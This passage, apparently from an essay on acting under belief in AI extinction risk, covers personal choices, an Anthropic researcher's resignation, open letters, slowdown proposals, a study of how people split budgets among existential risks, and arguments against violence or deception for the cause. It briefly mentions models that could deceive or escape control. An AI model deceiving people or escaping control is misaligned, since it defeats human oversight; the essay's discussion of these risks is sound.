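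People who decide to live more fully now usually assume that the danger is high and that they can't do much about it. They may be happier even if they are mistaken about AI, since many people work too much and see too little of their friends. But they may also reach 70 with no money. They are giving up a future they assume is unlikely, so their choice is justified only at a much higher probability of disaster than the first person's is, unless the pleasures they choose cost little.

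Whether someone should work on preventing extinction depends more on how much they can reduce the risk than on how likely extinction is. Lowering the chance by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, counting only people now alive, whether the chance started at 50 percent or 2 percent. A nurse who thinks extinction is likely but can do little to prevent it may therefore have good reason to take her holidays early and little reason to retrain. An engineer who thinks extinction is unlikely but helps design AI chips could have good reason to work on prevention and little reason to take holidays early.

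Soares combines a very high estimate of the risk with a strong belief that people can change the outcome. C. S. Lewis wanted people to be doing ordinary human things when the bomb came, but Soares told his interviewer that he would want them to be lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties. This is a fair reply from someone with his opportunities, but most people have fewer, and even he finds it hard to predict what will work. When Coxon contacted him shortly before resigning, Soares advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting. After Coxon's resignation became news around the world, Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him.

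People who devote themselves to prevention can exhaust themselves, neglect their families or find it hard to lower their estimate of the risk after building their lives around it. But they don't have to give up everything else. The person who compared shorter timelines to a terminal diagnosis moved into AI work and gave only to charities that reduce existential risk, but also kept saving for retirement, spent a little more freely and threw more parties.

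## What the belief asks of employees, voters and governments

Few people have the opportunities that Nate Soares or an AI chip designer has. Most have a vote, but one vote almost never decides an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Voting can still make sense at such odds if enough depends on the result.

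### What one person's influence is worth

Suppose one candidate's policies would leave the chance that AI kills everyone 0.1 percentage points lower than the other's. That difference is worth 8 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive, so a one in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth about 0.13 lives. Few people do that much good in an hour. But this estimate assumes the voter knows which candidate is better. If she is only 55 percent sure, and a wrong vote would do as much harm as a right one would do good, her vote is worth a tenth as much, and it would take 75 such voters to save one life in expectation. She still has a good reason to vote, but she has a stronger reason to find out first what the candidates would do.

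This arithmetic sets no limit on what a person owes, since there is always another hour to give. A less demanding view treats reducing the danger as a shared civic duty, like jury service. Shulman and Thornley would spend $10 billion on AI over ten years, or about $30 in total for each American. On this view, a nurse who pays her taxes, votes and occasionally writes to her representative has done her part. Her email may only add one to a staffer's count of people who want AI regulated, but politicians learn what voters want partly from such counts. An engineer at an AI company owes more, because she knows things outsiders don't and few others could do her part.

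However, thinking in shares can mislead people about what they achieve. Derek Parfit imagined four people who can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. Each rescuer's share seems to be 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to take a place on the platform, one of the four could leave and save ten other people elsewhere, and all 110 would live. People may be able to judge how much effort they owe by their fair share, but to decide where to put that effort they have to ask what would happen without them.

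### Leaving, staying and speaking out

Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, at Anthropic. He left after four months without any equity, because employees' shares vest only after six, according to Mint. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what would happen as the race became closer. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

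International Business Times reports that Coxon first decided only that he couldn't be part of the work any more, and later concluded that his resignation might be useful. The first reason can apply without the second. If the work wrongs the people it endangers, an engineer should stop even if the company replaces him the next day, just as a driver should refuse to help a bank robber who could find another driver. But resigning does little to slow a company that can easily replace him, so most of the effect depends on who hears about his resignation and whether they believe him.

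Giving up the equity probably made Coxon more believable, since he no longer stood to gain from making Anthropic's technology sound powerful. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that some supporters of fast AI development still saw his exit as part of a plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had made the decision on his own and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

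Within days of Coxon's resignation, the leaders of rival AI companies agreed that it was time to slow down. It is hard to tell how much the resignation influenced them. Amodei gave two other reasons for changing his mind: the growing ability of AI to build its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Sam Altman had already said in July that companies might have to pace development. The resignation may mainly have made it harder for the leaders to delay agreeing publicly.

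Evan Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment research. If he left and his successor were slightly worse, the world would lose some safety research. Coxon's departure removed someone who was making models more capable. The same belief can therefore give Hubinger a reason to stay and Coxon a reason to leave. The distinction is imperfect, because alignment research also makes a model easier to sell, and a respected safety team may reassure hesitant customers and recruits.

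Amodei's broader case for building AI is that a company can encourage its competitors to adopt responsible practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works best for the company in the lead, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, so the benefit of raising others to them is too small to justify making everyone race faster.

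Employees who stay at an AI company to influence it should be able to name a decision that went differently because they were there. They should also decide in advance what would make them leave, since their salary, shares and friendships will tempt them to relax that condition later. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of how Amodei would discover this, and employees relying on that promise should ask how he would.

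Employees can also speak out without leaving. One version of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies as signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz explains that this let people sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. The letter also doesn't mention extinction, so it is good evidence that many employees want the ability to slow down, but weak evidence of how many expect a catastrophe.

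The letter appeals to government because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race together, but each would most like to race while the other slows and least like to slow while the other races. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down helps only if each company can check that the other is keeping it.

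An employee who criticises the company alone has a similar problem. The Hill quotes an earlier letter in which AI employees said that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Some feared retaliation. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much safer, and workers can also threaten to quit together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless its board reinstated Altman, and he was back within a week. A similar threat over safety would be harder to organise, because a slowdown could reduce the value of employees' shares, whereas bringing Altman back seemed likely to protect it.

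### A halt, a slowdown or better defences

People who fear superintelligence disagree about what governments should do partly because they disagree about how long making it safe would take. Yudkowsky and Soares think it could take generations, so they want a halt. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment then to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in instructive ways, so researchers would now have something to study.

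Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the benefits of AI, believes it can be made safe and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would combine a slowdown with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft.

Amodei proposes that a company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, likes the idea but expects it to gain little time. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates, using the group's model, that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which would gain about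 two weeks if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates are very uncertain and come from people who want a longer slowdown, and Amodei would let a regulator extend the period. Still, a voter who supports his plan in order to gain an extra year or two should ask what would provide the rest of that time.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks many years are needed, far more than America's lead over China. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei could agree about the value of every human life and still disagree about this policy, because Lifland expects to need many more years than Amodei does.

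Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for a halt or a slowdown, and would rather governments made society more resilient. Better defences for hospitals and power grids would be useful even if nobody built a superintelligence. If MIRI is right, though, they would not be nearly enough, because a superintelligence could find some other way to attack.

A mistaken belief would do harm in any of these cases. A needless halt lasting decades would deprive people of cures. A two-year slowdown would achieve little if alignment took thirty years, and a government that relied on resilience might have prepared for the wrong attacker.

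### Measures that several positions can support

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the need to learn more about it. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports all three and also favors a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor count audits and monitoring among the ordinary ways to control a technology. But Mowshowitz says that companies which promised evaluators employee-like access haven't fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property. A company could also write a risk report that satisfied the law but contained little useful information.

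Amodei would also make companies disclose serious incidents. Pessimists could use the reports to look for signs that models were escaping control. Narayanan and Kapoor, who complain that too little is known about how attackers actually use AI, would get some of the evidence they want. Better defences against engineered pandemics should have wide support too, since Shulman and Thornley calculate that they are justified even if a government cares only about its own living citizens.

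Preparing to slow down is more controversial than gathering information, but less so than slowing down now. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* asks for would probably overlap with those MIRI wants for its off switch, such as ways to track hardware and check what developers are doing with it. Someone who thinks the danger is remote could support building these tools as insurance, while someone who thinks it is close might worry that companies would use the preparations as an excuse to keep racing. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably ask who would control the tools, since a government able to shut down every large AI project would have great power over its rivals and critics.

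There is less agreement about what should happen once an evaluator finds something wrong. Amodei and Lifland would both let a government block the release of a dangerous model, or even its training. Narayanan and Kapoor would generally rather strengthen defences than restrict models. Most Americans say in polls that they would require companies to meet independent safety standards, but that doesn't settle how dangerous a model must be to fail them.

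### Dividing money among several dangers

Governments also have to decide how to divide spending between AI and other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the threats are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

Suppose the chance of surviving one threat is 0.9 and the chance of surviving another is 0.5. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. If a government can add five percentage points to either, it has two options:

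0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475

0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495

If humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one threat and a 50 percent chance of surviving another, improving the lower chance is better, because an improvement only helps if humanity also survives the other threat. Adding five points to the lower chance is useful 90 percent of the time, compared with only half the time for the higher one.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best way to divide a budget when more spending always brings a proportional improvement. They write the overall chance of survival as

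*S* = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × …

Here *s* is the chance of surviving a threat if nobody spends anything on it, *v* is the amount spent, and *a* is how much each unit of money adds to the chance. The first unit of money spent on a threat raises *S* by the proportion *a*/*s*, so money should go first to the threat with the lowest *s*/*a*. Spending raises the chance of surviving that threat, and with it the ratio of that chance to *a*, so eventually it may be better to spend some of the money on another threat. In the example, money works equally well on both threats, so all of it should go to the second until its survival chance reaches 0.9.

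To see whether people divide money this way, the researchers asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk. In each task, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three unnamed disasters. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce its probability. Each participant did six of 120 tasks. The first experiment, in November 2023, included 783 people who completed it and passed an attention check.

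The participants spread the money too evenly. In the example above, an even split would add 2.5 points to each chance and end up with 0.486 instead of 0.495. They also responded too weakly to how likely humanity was to survive each disaster. When the researchers fitted a simple rule to people's choices, the weight on survival chances was 0.97, but matching the best choices would have required 3.63. Participants were better at directing money to the disasters it could do most to prevent. Their weight on the effect of spending was 2.39, much closer to the 2.98 required.

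In a second experiment, with 1,289 participants, the researchers described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. They also told some participants how many times larger that chance would become if the whole budget went to preventing that disaster. Neither change improved people's choices, and 59 percent of those given the second figure failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in total risk, so that they don't have to do the multiplication themselves.

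The participants were members of the public, and the researchers say that policymakers should take the same test. The first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth million, so spreading money around makes more sense in practice than it did in these tasks.

Multiplying the survival chances matters little when the dangers are small. If the chances are 0.98 and 0.99, adding half a percentage point to the first raises the overall chance by 0.495 points and adding it to the second raises it by 0.49, so a government can ignore the difference. The multiplication matters much more when one danger is large. If someone gives humanity a 5 percent chance of surviving AI and a 90 percent chance of surviving pandemics, five points of progress on AI add 4.5 points to the overall chance, while five points on pandemics add only a quarter of a point. A pessimist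 should therefore put nearly everything into AI, provided the money can improve the odds. The formula also ignores every disaster short of extinction, even a pandemic that killed 100 million people, so no government should use it as its only guide.

### What great stakes do not justify

If expected lives were all that mattered, people could justify almost anything by pointing to the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, lowering that risk by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, so killing one person to achieve it would seem justified. Nobody could check whether a killing had an effect that small, so a murderer could always claim that it did.

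Most people think individuals have rights that such calculations can't override. Someone may use force against an attacker who is about to kill them if nothing milder would work. An engineer whose research adds slightly to a disputed danger some years away is not in the attacker's position. She hasn't agreed to die for other people's safety, and if she were killed, her employer would hire someone else.

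Some philosophers think that rights give way when enough lives are at stake. Even they would need very good evidence that violence would prevent the disaster and that nothing else could. Feeling certain isn't such evidence. Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, was sure that technological society was destroying human freedom. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995, but they didn't stop technology from developing.

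If a thousand people each feel certain that an attack would save the world, and one of them is right, he can't tell himself apart from the others by how sure he feels. Every attack could make companies more secretive and discredit the people trying to negotiate a slowdown, so allowing all thousand to act might well increase the danger, even though one of the attacks, on its own, would save billions.

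Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that hadn't joined an agreement to halt AI. A government can answer to voters and courts in a way that a lone attacker can't, but its airstrike could kill people who had broken no law of their own country. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike could start a war that also threatens humanity.

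There are objections to deception too, though it can seem much milder than violence. A campaigner who believes the risk is 5 percent might tell voters it is 50 percent so that they would do more about it. She would be taking a decision away from people who have a right to make it, and if they found out, they would be less likely to believe an honest warning. The same objection applies to playing the danger down. According to International Business Times, Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. If so, the public is deciding how much risk to accept based on what those people think sounds sensible.

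Governments that feel certain can do more harm than individuals who do. Many experts feared overpopulation when Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in India in 1975. During the emergency, officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under coercion. The mass famines those experts had predicted did not come, mostly because farmers grew more food.

Emergency powers are especially unsuitable for a danger that could last for generations, as MIRI thinks this one might, because whoever holds them would also decide when the emergency was over. An ordinary law can restrict what companies build just as strictly, while courts review how officials use it and legislators have to renew it. Amodei wants governments to follow a defined process before blocking any model, to prevent arbitrary and secret judgements. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid contested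 judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so poor. He would still give them that power, so it is more important that someone else can overrule them.
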